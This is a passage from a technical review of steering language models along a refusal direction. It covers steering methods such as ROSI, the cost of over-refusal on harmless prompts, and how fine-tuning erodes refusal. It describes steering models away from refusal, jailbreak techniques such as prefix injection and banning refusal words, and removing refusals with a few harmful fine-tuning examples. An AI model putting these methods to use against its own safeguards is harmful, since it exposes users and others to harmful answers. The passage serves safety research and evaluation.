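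Classifiers also transfer unequally between the two kinds of refusal. A classifier that Son and colleagues trained to separate safety refusals from their matches was right 80 to 86 percent of the time on knowledge refusals. One trained on knowledge refusals was right only 58 to 63 percent of the time on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50. They infer that the model first selects refusal, then specifies the reason in its last layers. The shared direction favours words such as "sorry" and "regret", while the difference between the two directions separates words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Another possible reason for the weak transfer is that a classifier can spot knowledge refusals by features such as fictional names, which don't help it spot safety refusals.

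Steering shows that the overlap has practical effects. Qwen3-4B originally answered that it didn't recall a film character who did not exist. When Itai and colleagues subtracted the safety direction, it invented an actress for the role. A change meant to affect only safety can therefore alter whether a model admits ignorance.

### Llama, Qwen and Gemma

Son and colleagues also added each direction to their three further-trained models and counted refusals of the harmless matches. For both directions, the increase in refusals was large in Llama, moderate but consistent in Qwen, and smaller in Gemma. Random vectors of the same length did not have this effect.

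Gemma's place in this ranking may reflect the length of its activations rather than how hard its refusal is to steer. Son and colleagues added vectors of the same length to every model, up to a strength of 20, but typical activations are longer in some models than in others. A vector of length 20 has less effect on an activation of length 200 than on one of length 20. Results from Cheng and colleagues support this explanation. They added the full difference in means instead of a vector of fixed length, and their steered Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model than the Gemma that Son and colleagues tested, refused every harmless prompt. This shows that a Gemma model can respond strongly to a vector of suitable length.

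### What an added vector acts on

Cheng and colleagues traced the effect of an added refusal vector through their three models. They ran each model on the same text with and without the vector, then estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the changed reply. Between 8 and 11 percent of the connections after the steered layer were enough to reproduce 85 percent of the effect, and the rest reproduced almost none of it.

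Much of the effect passes through attention, which has two parts. Attention scores set how much each token draws on each earlier token, and attention values set what information it draws. To find out which part matters, Cheng and colleagues blocked the vector's influence on one part at a time. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmless prompts that each model still answered despite the added refusal vector. A higher percentage means the blocked part mattered more.

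| Influence of the vector blocked | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| On attention scores | 3 | 14 | 7 |
| On attention values | 57 | 99 | 49 |
| On attention values, direct part only | 35 | 89 | 19 |
| On MLP inputs, direct part only | 29 | 53 | 62 |

Blocking the vector's influence on attention scores weakened steering by only 8.8 percentage points on average, while blocking its influence on attention values weakened it by 64 points. These averages cover both these tests and matching ones in which the vector was subtracted. In Llama, blocking the influence on values almost completely stopped the vector from steering the model towards refusal.

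The arithmetic of attention shows what the direct part does. If aᵢ is the score that a token gives to earlier token i, the attention head writes

W_O W_V Σ aᵢhᵢ,

where the matrices W_V and W_O produce the values and the output. The scores add up to 1. If αs is added to every hᵢ and the scores stay the same, the output therefore changes by αW_O W_V s, whatever the prompt is. (This leaves out a rescaling step that comes before attention and can change the size of the addition but not its direction.) When Cheng and colleagues translated these additions into words, one head in Gemma gave "prohibition" and "forbidding".

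An added vector mostly inserts the same content into every prompt and barely changes which parts of the prompt the model attends to. It probably can't help a model detect a harmful request hidden in a long story, but it can make the model more likely to refuse if it has partly detected the harm. This fits the finding by Jiachen Zhao and others, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

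The same study helps to explain why several directions can work. Cheng and colleagues trained two other refusal vectors by different methods in Gemma and Llama. The cosines between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, but the connections they relied on overlapped by about 90 percent or more, and the connections found for one vector reproduced most of the effect of another. Two dissimilar vectors can both overlap with a third, as in the example where (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) both overlap with (1, 1, 0). If two vectors each have a cosine of 0.5 with the direction that later layers respond to, and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Some of the independent directions in the literature may therefore act through the same mechanism. However, Cheng and colleagues compared vectors at only one layer of each model and did not study instructed or knowledge refusals.

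### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before their final answer, and it influences the tokens that follow. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tested how this affects steering in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They steered the model away from refusal on 100 harmful requests that it normally refuses.

Steering made the model comply in at most 39 percent of cases when its original chain of thought was kept, or 43 percent with a vector taken from the end of the reasoning. The rate was 70 percent with no chain of thought and 94 percent when the model wrote a new one under steering. After the steering was switched off, that new chain of thought still led to compliance in 48 percent of cases. So a written argument for refusing partly counteracts the vector, and one for complying can lead to compliance even without steering.

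Itai and colleagues found that steering followed nearly the same pattern in Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode on or off. This appears to conflict with Yang and colleagues' results, but Itai and colleagues' model wrote its reasoning while being steered, the condition in which Yang and colleagues found the strongest effect. Adding the direction for ambiguous questions also changed the reasoning. Asked when a bill on the Pledge of Allegiance was introduced, the unsteered model confidently gave a wrong date, while the steered model noted that there had been several bills and asked which one the user meant.

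Yang and colleagues tested only one model and did not report adding the vector to increase refusal. If their result also holds when the vector is added, steering that starts after the reasoning has finished will have to counteract any argument for complying that the model has already written. ROSI changes the weights, so it affects both the reasoning and the answer and should avoid this problem. Nobody has tested this on the nine aligned models that Abu Shairah and colleagues edited, none of which writes out its reasoning first.

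### How post-training changes the effect of steering

How a model was trained to refuse also affects how much an added vector can strengthen refusal. Nguyen and colleagues steered the plain SFT, reasoning-based SFT and ORPO versions of their Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. In Gemma and Qwen, they compared two sets of five layers: the "recognition" layers, where the refusal direction is largest relative to the activations, and the "execution" layers, where replacing the activations changes refusal the most. The table shows by how many percentage points steering towards refusal reduced the attack success rate on 250 jailbreak prompts.

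| Model and training | Recognition layers | Execution layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, SFT | 8.0 | 4.6 |
| Gemma, SFT with reasoning | 18.8 | 5.8 |
| Qwen, SFT | 28.2 | 10.8 |

Steering worked better in the recognition layers in all three cases. The reduction was largest in Qwen, but Qwen's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, collapsed when Nguyen and colleagues steered those layers. Some of the replies judged safe may therefore have been garbled text. Gemma's results are more convincing because its MMLU scores stayed within about four points for each training method. The Gemma version trained with reasoning improved more than twice as much as the one trained with plain SFT, so the training method seems to matter, although this comparison covers only one model family.

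Llama's score on MMLU, a knowledge test, fell fastest. In the SFT version it dropped from 35.5 percent to 16.5 percent at a strength of 5 and to zero at 10. MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25 percent, and a score of zero means the model had stopped giving usable answers. Reasoning-based training slowed the decline, but the score still fell to 24.5 percent at a strength of 5 and 4 percent at 10.

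Nguyen and colleagues attribute the differences between models to how much safety and general ability overlap inside each one. Llama reacted most strongly, Qwen less and Gemma least, the same order that Son and colleagues found. Differences in activation length could also explain this pattern. If Llama's activations are shorter, adding the vector at a given strength would both induce more refusal and do more damage in that model. Measuring strength as a fraction of the typical activation length would help separate the two explanations.

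After ORPO training, only 3.4 percent of jailbreaks succeeded against Gemma without steering, which left little room for an added vector to lower that rate. The model's main fault was over-refusal, so Nguyen and colleagues steered it away from refusal. It then refused 20.4 percent of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, down from 31.2 percent, and successful attacks rose only slightly. Steering single attention heads had little effect on the SFT version of Gemma and made the SFT version of Llama repeat itself, so the whole residual stream seems a better place to add the vector than a single head.

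### What one vector can add

For ordinary safety refusals, one well-chosen vector should give most of the increase in refusal that a developer can get from adding fixed directions. Wang and colleagues found little benefit from adding more, so using only one direction probably isn't what limits ROSI in a normally aligned model. The vector is most likely to help with harmful requests that the model partly recognises but still answers. However, Wang and colleagues measured how well extra directions induce refusal of harmless prompts, not how well they block jailbreaks, so several directions might still be more selective. In Evseev and colleagues' uncensored Llama model, for example, a combination of directions worked where the plain mean had failed.

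A single safety vector works poorly for making a model follow an operator's rules about which subjects to discuss. Refusals under such rules depend on instructions or on the subject of the question, and the safety direction has little effect on them. A bank that wants its assistant to decline medical questions needs a vector and a gate built for that purpose, or simply an instruction.

Adding a safety vector may also make the model say "I don't know" more often, since refusals for safety and refusals for lack of knowledge overlap. But the vector doesn't help the model recognize what it doesn't know, so it will affect questions the model could have answered as well as those it couldn't. A developer who adds the vector should therefore test the model on answerable and unanswerable factual questions as well as harmful requests.

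## The cost in helpfulness

Adding a refusal vector can make a model refuse plainly harmless requests, refuse harmless requests that look harmful, or keep answering but get more answers wrong. Each of these problems can occur without the others, so each needs its own test.

| Cost | Example | Test that detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing plainly harmless requests | The model won't write a thank-you note | Everyday instructions, such as those in Alpaca |
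| Refusing harmless requests that look harmful | The model won't explain how to kill a frozen computer program | XSTest, or harmless prompts written to resemble particular harmful ones |
| Losing ability | The model gets sums wrong that it used to get right | MMLU, GSM8K and other tests with known answers |

### Why multiple-choice tests can miss refusals

The questions in MMLU and similar benchmarks are mostly academic and rarely resemble harmful requests. The scoring can also hide refusals, because testing software often compares only the probabilities the model gives to the listed answers and takes the highest as its answer.

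Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.90 to "I", the start of "I'm sorry", and 0.06, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 to the letters A, B, C and D. The software records A, the most likely of the four letters. If A is correct, the model gets the mark, although in a real conversation it would probably have refused.

Other software lets the model write a reply and then searches it for an answer letter. Refusals and garbled text both count as wrong answers, so the score alone doesn't show which occurred.

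### What ROSI costs

Abu Shairah and colleagues drew the 512 instructions for their benign compliance test at random from Alpaca. They also ran six benchmarks: MMLU, HellaSwag (choosing how a short passage continues), the easy and hard sets of ARC (school science), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). The table gives percentages before and after the edit, and the average change across the six benchmarks in percentage points, calculated from the individual scores.

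| Model | Benign compliance | BoolQ | Average benchmark change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 99.4 → 99.0 | 63.7 → 61.4 | −0.57 |
| Llama 2 7B | 98.8 → 99.8 | 79.6 → 79.8 | +0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.6 → 99.6 | 84.0 → 83.8 | −0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.2 → 95.9 | 69.3 → 68.7 | −0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 98.6 → 91.4 | 67.6 → 63.2 | −0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 99.6 → 98.6 | 80.1 → 77.4 | −0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100.0 → 99.0 | 86.4 → 86.2 | +0.08 |
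| Qwen2.5 14B | 100.0 → 99.4 | 88.0 → 85.8 | +0.17 |
| Yi 6B | 99.6 → 97.7 | 82.8 → 84.2 | +1.35 |

Compliance fell most in the two smallest models. Qwen2.5 0.5B failed to comply with about 7 of the 512 instructions before the edit and about 44 after it, a 7.2-point drop in compliance. Llama 3.2 1B's failures rose from about 4 to about 21, a 3.3-point drop. (The paper lists this drop as 3.9 points, and Yi's drop of 1.9 points as 1.7, but neither figure matches the rates beside it.) In the other models, compliance changed by ten prompts or fewer. Llama 2 7B complied slightly more often after the edit. This could be chance, or it could be because ROSI's formula can push a model away from refusal on some prompts.

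Abu Shairah and colleagues write that the vast majority of models changed by less than 0.5 percent on average across the benchmarks, but their scores support this for only five of the nine. TruthfulQA scores rose in every model, by 0.7 to 2.9 points. A more cautious model may do better on TruthfulQA because the test rewards rejecting popular falsehoods. Without TruthfulQA, the average fell in eight of the nine models, though the largest drop, in Qwen2.5 0.5B, was only 1.3 points.

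The largest falls were on BoolQ, including 2.2 points for Qwen2.5 14B, which lost almost nothing on the other benchmarks. Perhaps pushing a model towards refusal also makes it more likely to answer "no". To test this, one could count its mistakes separately for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and questions whose correct answer is "no".

In the uncensored Dolphin models, ROSI reduced compliance by at most 0.6 points and hardly changed the benchmark averages when the developers extracted the vector with a safety system prompt. Without that prompt, the Dolphin version of Llama 3.2 1B lost accuracy that the compliance test did not detect. It still complied with all 512 instructions, but its MMLU score fell from 35.3 to 30.1 percent and its ARC-Easy score from 65.7 to 58.3 percent.

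Alpaca instructions are easy cases, and Abu Shairah and colleagues report no test on harmless prompts that look harmful, which a refusal vector seems most likely to make a model refuse. Chhabra and colleagues measured increases in refusal after applying ROSI to fine-tuned models, which suggests that the loss of helpfulness can be larger than the Alpaca results imply.

### How over-refusal grows with strength

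*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* contains the most detailed measurements of how refusal and over-refusal change as the added vector gets stronger. The researchers computed eleven refusal directions, each from 32 prompts that a model should decline and 32 that it should answer. Some directions came from harmful requests, such as asking for help with crimes, and others from requests that a model should decline for another reason, such as questions that treat it as a human or leave out necessary information.

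The test for every direction used the same 200 prompts: 50 harmful prompts that the unsteered model refused, 50 harmful prompts that it answered, 50 harmless prompts that it refused and 50 harmless prompts that it answered. Because the unsteered model refused half of the harmless prompts, this is a much harder test than Alpaca. WildGuard classified each reply as a refusal or not. In a separate check on XSTest replies, its labels matched the human ones 96 percent of the time when the annotators agreed with each other.

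The table shows results for five of the directions in Gemma 2 9B. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, then the percentage of harmless prompts refused.

| Source of the direction | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in general | 95 / 25 | 97 / 59 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 100 |
| Help with crimes | 95 / 22 | 98 / 66 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
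| Unqualified professional advice | 94 / 29 | 98 / 82 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Treating the model as human | 95 / 24 | 95 / 38 | 100 / 66 | 100 / 97 |
| Incomplete requests | 94 / 20 | 92 / 38 | 94 / 47 | 98 / 88 |

Once the model refuses nearly all harmful prompts, increasing the vector's strength further mostly makes it refuse more harmless ones. Raising the strength of the crime direction from 10 to 30 made the model refuse 3 more of the 100 harmful prompts and 44 more of the 100 harmless ones. At a strength of 60, it refused every prompt.

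The eleven directions differ much more in over-refusal at a strength of 30 than at 10 or 100. The rates range from 20 to 29 percent at 10, from 38 to 82 percent at 30, and from 88 to 100 percent at 100. The directions with lower rates at 30 may simply need more strength to have the same effect, rather than being more selective. For example, the crime direction at 30 blocked 98 percent of harmful prompts with 66 percent over-refusal, and the direction from questions that treat the model as human gave 100 and 66 percent at 60. A fair comparison would match the directions on the share of harmful prompts blocked, as Kasliwal and colleagues tried to do with weight edits.

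It is unclear how much a strength of 10 improves on the unsteered model. By design, the unsteered model should refuse half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. That would mean that adding a refusal vector halved over-refusal, which makes little sense. The stated baseline therefore probably doesn't apply to these measurements. The paper also gives two sets of results for a strength of 100 that differ by up to six points, so small differences between directions mean little, but a rise from 22 to 66 percent is too large to dismiss.

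Results from Llama 3 8B give some evidence that adding the vector at low strength can be a better trade-off. As the strength rose from 0 to 1, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 44 percent to between 46 and 60 percent, depending on the direction, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 26 percent to between 30 and 34 percent. However, the accuracy figures printed beside these rates are inconsistent with them, so at least one set must be wrong. At a strength of 2.5, most directions made Llama refuse at least 90 percent of both kinds of prompt.

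The choice of direction also affects what the model says when it refuses. With the direction from questions that treat the model as human, Gemma attributed all 25 refusals to its own limitations, such as having no body. With the crime direction, it framed 88 percent of refusals as a matter of safety or ethics. The requests were harmful, but if the same happens with harmless ones, the vector will determine whether a wrongly refused user is told that the model is incapable or that the request is immoral.

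### Harmless prompts close to a known failure

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested steering on the harmless prompts most likely to be refused, those that closely resemble a harmful prompt the model has answered. They collected 50 confirmed cases of such failures for each of eight open models and tested steering on four of the models. Another language model wrote 29 variations of each harmful prompt. Nineteen kept the harmful intent but changed the wording, language, punctuation or spelling. Five kept the structure of the request but asked for something harmless, and five used its most harmful words in a harmless question. For a request about silencing a pistol, a harmless variation might ask why pistols are so loud.

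The table compares a constant refusal vector, applied to every prompt, with CAST, AdaSteer and AlphaSteer, which vary the steering according to the prompt. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful prompts the model refused, then the percentage of harmless prompts it did not refuse.

| Model | Unsteered | Constant vector | CAST | AdaSteer | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.1 / 98.6 | 95.6 / 66.8 | 82.5 / 82.4 | 87.9 / 84.4 | 92.5 / 94.2 |
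| Mistral 7B | 32.2 / 99.2 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 73.2 / 95.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2 / 97.1 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 87.7 / 73.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 / 98.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 | 58.5 / 76.8 | 87.6 / 86.7 | 65.8 / 94.8 |

The constant vector blocked most harmful prompts in all four models, but it also made Llama refuse about half of the harmless ones and Gemma more than two thirds. With AdaSteer, Gemma blocked slightly more harmful prompts than with the constant vector and refused only 13.3 percent of the harmless ones. Much of the constant vector's excess refusal in Gemma was therefore avoidable.

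The comparison is somewhat unfair to the constant vector. Canesse and colleagues chose its strength to maximise refusal of harmful prompts without badly damaging the text, and a weaker vector would presumably have caused fewer refusals of harmless ones. The other methods were also trained on prompts of the same kind as the test prompts, while the constant vector came from ordinary instructions paired with refusing and compliant phrases. In a fifth model, the much larger Llama 4 Scout, the constant vector left 94.5 percent of harmless prompts unrefused but blocked only 62.5 percent of harmful ones.

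The same experiments show that MMLU alone can be a misleading measure of lost helpfulness. CAST lowered Llama's MMLU score only from 68.28 to 68.21 percent, but raised its refusal rate on harmless prompts by 26.3 points. AlphaSteer lowered Gemma's MMLU score by 10.2 points, but raised its refusal rate on harmless prompts by only 4.0. A developer who ran only one of these tests would have missed the larger loss in one of the two cases.

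Over-refusal also had different causes in different models. AlphaSteer in Llama mostly refused harmless prompts that shared a harmful request's structure, and rarely those that shared only its vocabulary. CAST in Gemma more often refused prompts because of their vocabulary. XSTest's harmless prompts mainly sound dangerous because of their wording, so a model could do well on it and still refuse harmless questions because they have the same format as a known jailbreak.

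ROSI was not among the methods tested. Its push varies, so results for a constant vector don't directly apply to it, but developers who use it should check for the same problem.

### Vectors added for other purposes

Developers also steer models for reasons unrelated to refusal, such as making them less prone to flattery. Any such vector can change refusal if it overlaps with the refusal direction r. Adding m times a vector v gives

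r · h′ = r · h + m (v · r),

so the component along r changes by m(v · r), exactly as it would if the developer added r itself with α = m(v · r).

In the earlier example with r = (0.6, 0.8, 0), suppose v = (1, −2, 2) makes the model more informal. Then v · r = 0.6 − 1.6 = −1. Adding mv with m = 1.5 lowers a harmful prompt from 7.0 to 5.5 along r, so if the model refuses only above 6, it now answers the prompt.

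Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, using nine vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. They tested six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on harmful and harmless requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. They presented the harmful requests both unaltered and with two simple attacks. One attack adds an instruction not to apologise or use words typical of refusals, and the other, called prefix injection, adds an instruction to begin with a given compliant sentence.

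Steering raised attack success by as much as 57 percentage points and lowered it by as much as 50. The change was closely correlated with the cosine between each vector and the refusal direction. Under prefix injection, the correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five models. It was only 0.15 in Qwen2.5 3B, though that model followed the general pattern without an attack and under the ban on refusal words. In Qwen2.5 7B, when the cosine was 0.1 higher, attack success fell by about 12.5 more points per unit of m. Each correlation is based on only nine vectors, but so many correlations this strong are unlikely to have occurred by chance.

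In the Qwen models, a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights pointed partly towards refusal and sharply raised the share of harmless requests that the models refused. A vector for self-awareness pointed the other way and lowered that share, but it also made the models easier to attack. A developer who tested only harmless requests could wrongly conclude that the self-awareness vector had improved the models.

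Li and colleagues then removed each vector's component along r before adding it. In the example, this changes (1, −2, 2) to (1.6, −1.2, 2), whose dot product with r is zero. The average size of the effect on attack success fell by only 11 to 25 percent, depending on the model. Most of the effect should have disappeared if the overlap with r were the whole cause. The remaining part of the vector may overlap with other directions that influence refusal, or later layers may turn it back into a component along r. Cheng and colleagues' finding that dissimilar refusal vectors act through many of the same connections fits either explanation. In practice, the cosine helps identify risky vectors, but removing the overlap does little to fix them.

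Three of the nine vectors moved MMLU scores by up to 8.5 points in Llama 2 7B and 12.3 points in Qwen2.5 7B, so the team is too generous in describing the models' general abilities as virtually unchanged by steering. The largest change in Qwen was an increase, from 46.1 to 58.4 percent. Steering may have changed how often the model gave its answer in a form the scoring software recognised, since it probably didn't teach the model anything and the unsteered score is far below the 71.8 percent that Abu Shairah and colleagues report for the same model.

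A refusal vector that overlaps with a vector for self-awareness or sycophancy also pushes the model along that trait, because the dot product of two vectors is the same in either order. Li and colleagues did not test whether adding the refusal vector noticeably changes such traits.

### Counting both kinds of error

Abu Shairah and colleagues defend the results for their smallest models by noting that refusal of harmful requests rose by more points than compliance with harmless ones fell. This comparison makes sense only if the two kinds of request are equally common. Most users of most models ask for nothing harmful, so even a small rise in over-refusal can affect many more people than a large rise in refusal of harmful requests.

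Take Llama 3.2 1B, and suppose that

- the model receives 100,000 requests, of which 1 percent are harmful
- the harmful requests resemble the 550 plain instructions in the ROSI tests
- the harmless requests resemble the 512 Alpaca instructions.

ROSI raises the harm refusal rate from 79.5 to 92.7 percent and lowers benign compliance from 99.2 to 95.9 percent. If 1,000 of 100,000 requests are harmful, it prevents 132 harmful answers and adds about 3,270 refusals of harmless requests, or about 25 mistaken refusals for every harmful answer prevented. The two counts would be equal only if 20 percent of requests were harmful.

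With the same assumptions, the ratio is about 10 to 1 for Yi 6B and 80 to 1 for Qwen2.5 0.5B. Whether 25 to 1 is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Refusing a request for a recipe is a nuisance, but the user can ask again or go elsewhere. One detailed answer about making a weapon could do far more harm than thousands of such refusals, although a 1-billion-parameter model may not be able to give a very useful answer. The ratio gets worse if some of the harmless requests look harmful, as they would on a medical or legal website.

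For the larger models, 512 prompts are too few for this calculation. Llama 3.1 8B showed no change in benign compliance, and its harm refusal rate rose by 0.9 points, which would prevent 9 harmful answers per 1,000 harmful requests. But one more refusal among the 512 Alpaca prompts would correspond to about 190 among 99,000 harmless requests, or more than 20 for every harmful answer prevented. A developer who expects few harmful requests therefore needs to test many thousands of harmless ones before concluding that the edit prevents enough harmful answers to justify the harmless requests it refuses.

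## What later fine-tuning does to the added refusal

Many people who download an open model train it further, perhaps on medical notes or a company's support emails. Benign fine-tuning uses harmless data to improve the model at some task, but it often weakens refusal by accident. In harmful fine-tuning, the data include examples of a model answering harmful requests, usually because the user wants to remove the refusals. An added refusal vector isn't of much use in an open model unless its effect lasts through benign fine-tuning, and lasting through harmful fine-tuning is far harder.

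Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported that fine-tuning aligned models on a small number of harmful examples sharply reduced their safety, and that fine-tuning on entirely benign data weakened it too (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, 2023).

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, compared benign and harmful fine-tuning in Llama 2 7B Chat. Their benign data combined 6,659 worked reasoning problems with 10,000 everyday instructions. For the harmful version, they added 100 examples in which the model complies with a harmful request. A GPT-4 judge scored the model's replies to harmful prompts from six test sets, on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). AdvBench and CatQA contain plain requests, and the other four contain jailbreaks.

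| Test | Before tuning | After benign tuning | After tuning with 100 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 1.03 | 2.02 | 3.42 |
| CatQA | 1.00 | 1.74 | 2.50 |
| SAP30 | 1.01 | 4.29 | 4.71 |
| CompObj | 1.05 | 4.49 | 3.92 |
| AutoDAN | 1.16 | 4.15 | 4.40 |
| PAIR | 1.96 | 3.26 | 3.61 |

Benign tuning weakened the model's safety mostly on jailbreaks. The model still handled most plain requests fairly safely, and tuning on the 100 harmful examples did the most damage there. A test that uses only plain requests can therefore miss much of the harm from benign tuning.

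### How the refusal direction drifts

To find the cause, Du and colleagues recomputed the refusal direction at intervals during benign training and measured its cosine with the original direction at each layer. In Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, the direction kept moving away from the original, and it moved most during the first pass through the data. It drifted strongly in the deeper layers of all three models. The team suggests that early training moves the direction most because the model's errors, and hence its weight changes, are largest then.

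Drift in the refusal direction could weaken the effect of an added vector even if fine-tuning doesn't change the vector. Suppose a developer has written a push of 5 along the original direction r into the weights, and the later layers come to respond to a new direction r′ whose cosine with r is 0.6. The push along r′ is then only 5 × 0.6 = 3. But the measured direction could also change because the difference in means has become a worse estimate of the old direction, so a measured change does not prove that the later layers respond to a new one.

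To test whether drift causes the loss of refusal, Du and colleagues developed ProCon, which discourages it during training. For each token of a training reply, ProCon records the dot product r · h in the original model and penalises any departure from it:

loss = task loss + λ Σ |r · h_now − r · h_original|,

where the sum covers every layer and every token of the reply. A small λ throughout training helped somewhat. A λ of 1 or 2 preserved more refusal but held back learning of the task, so the team applied the strong penalty only at the start, when drift is fastest, and then trained normally. They also tried adding 1,000 safety examples to the data. The next table gives the average success rate of the six kinds of harmful prompt, counting any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success.

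| Model | Before tuning | Ordinary tuning | Weak penalty throughout | Strong penalty at the start | Strong penalty at the start, plus safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1 | 61.2 | 28.8 | 20.5 | 12.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.7 | 71.3 | 62.7 | 37.9 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.9 | 69.1 | 36.3 | 33.5 | 17.6 |

Accuracy on the reasoning task always stayed within about one point of ordinary tuning. In Llama 2, the safety examples alone lowered the success rate only to 35.3 percent, so the penalty clearly contributed. The results fit the view that drift causes part of the damage, but the penalty also keeps the model closer to its original state in general, which might preserve some refusal by itself.

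In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10 harmful examples and tracked several refusal directions at once, using the cone described earlier. The activations of harmful prompts lost part of their component along the refusal directions, and the directions themselves rotated. A growing share of the change that each training step made to the activations also lay along these directions. For example, if a step changes an activation by (3, 4, 0) and the only refusal direction is (1, 0, 0), that share is 3/5. After ordinary LoRA training, between 69 and 75 percent of harmful prompts succeeded on three benchmarks.

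Their defence, RefusalGuard, freezes the model's weights and trains small edits to its activations, penalising the part of each edit that lies along the refusal directions. After training on the same 10 examples, the success rate was 2 percent or less in Llama and 3 percent or less in Gemma 2 9B. These figures need some caution because, on AdvBench, the protected Llama model reportedly refused 99 percent of requests, yet 21 percent of its replies received a top harmfulness rating. Those results can hardly both be true if "refused" and "harmful" have their usual meanings. Llama also solved fewer GSM8K problems with RefusalGuard (67 percent) than after ordinary LoRA training (76 percent).

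The loss of refusal also shows in the model's word choice. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) identified 50 tokens, including "I", "'m" and "cannot", that an aligned Qwen2.5 7B favours more than its base version does when replying to harmful prompts. Raising the scores of these tokens cut the success rate of harmful prompts from 33.5 to 0.5 percent, while raising the scores of 50 random tokens left it at 35 percent. When they fine-tuned the aligned model on mathematics mixed with harmful examples, its confidence in the 50 tokens fell along with its safety. This drop fits Labunets's account, in which refusal training pushes activations towards the opening words of a refusal. The defence Wang, Shi and colleagues propose penalises the model during fine-tuning for losing confidence in those tokens.

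All these defences change the training procedure, so they protect a model only if the person training it uses them. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can require them, but the publisher of downloadable weights cannot. A publisher can only change the weights before release, so it matters whether ROSI is applied before or after fine-tuning.

### ROSI before and after fine-tuning

Abu Shairah and colleagues tested both orders on Llama 2 7B Chat. They used LoRA of rank 32 to fine-tune it on Dolly 15k, a public collection of about 15,000 instructions with answers, for 3,000 steps of 8 examples each, or about 1.6 passes through the data. They then measured the harm refusal rate on the same 550 plain CatQA instructions as before.

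They also tested ROSI with SafeLoRA, a 2024 method that limits the damage LoRA does to safety. SafeLoRA subtracts the weights of an unaligned model, such as the base version, from those of an aligned one and uses the difference to define a subspace associated with alignment. In selected layers, it then projects the LoRA update onto that subspace and discards the rest. If the subspace were the single direction (1, 0), an update of (3, 4) would become (3, 0). SafeLoRA needs no extra training or data, but the discarded part may include changes that were useful for the task. Du and colleagues tested a method they describe in the same way, and in their Llama 2 model it lowered average attack success from 61 to 43 percent and reasoning accuracy from 66 to 57 percent.

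The results of all seven treatments follow, with the counts calculated from the percentages.

| Treatment of Llama 2 7B Chat | Harm refusal rate (%) | Harmful replies out of 550 |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 99.8 | 1 |
| LoRA | 82.7 | 95 |
| LoRA, then ROSI | 85.5 | 80 |
| ROSI, then LoRA | 98.6 | 8 |
| SafeLoRA | 95.5 | 25 |
| SafeLoRA, then ROSI | 98.9 | 6 |
| ROSI, then SafeLoRA | 100.0 | 0 |

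Adding the vector before fine-tuning prevented most of the damage, but adding it afterwards repaired little. Abu Shairah and colleagues compare adding it early to vaccination. They conclude that a rank-one update can't easily restore the model's representation of safety once fine-tuning has disrupted it.

The evidence for the first result is much stronger than for the second. With 550 prompts, a rate of 82.7 percent has a standard error of √(0.827 × 0.173 / 550), or about 1.6 percentage points. Treating the measurements as independent, the difference between 82.7 and 98.6 percent is more than nine times its standard error. The difference between 82.7 and 85.5 percent is only 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be chance.

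Every treatment was tested on the same prompts, so counting which replies changed would be more informative than comparing the two rates of harmful replies. A net drop of 15 harmful replies is probably a real improvement if late injection made 15 replies harmless and none harmful, but it may not be if late injection made 60 harmless and 45 harmful. Neither comparison accounts for randomness in training, and each fine-tuning result appears to come from one run.

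The test also covers only one benign dataset and one model, which had the highest refusal rate of the nine aligned models before any edit. Abu Shairah and colleagues report no fine-tuning on harmful data, so there is no evidence that early injection would withstand even the 10 harmful examples that Asif and Amiri used. They tested only plain requests after tuning, although benign tuning can reduce refusals of jailbreak prompts more. They also don't report how well the model learned from Dolly or how many harmless requests it refused afterwards. An edited model that learned less from the new data would also have kept more of its refusals.

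### Why the order might matter

It is not obvious that the order should make any difference. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed, so the two orders give

ROSI first: W + α s₁w₁ᵀ + B₁A₁

LoRA first: W + B₂A₂ + α s₂w₂ᵀ.

If the vectors, the strength and the LoRA updates were the same, the two sums would be identical, so the order can matter only if at least one of them changes.

LoRA may learn a different update when it starts from the edited model, which is roughly what the vaccination account proposes. Or the late vector s₂ may be worse, because the fine-tuned model treats harmful and harmless prompts more alike, as the Dolphin models do. The average row w changes too, but only by the average row of the LoRA update. Abu Shairah and colleagues don't say whether they recomputed the vector for late injection or what strength they used.

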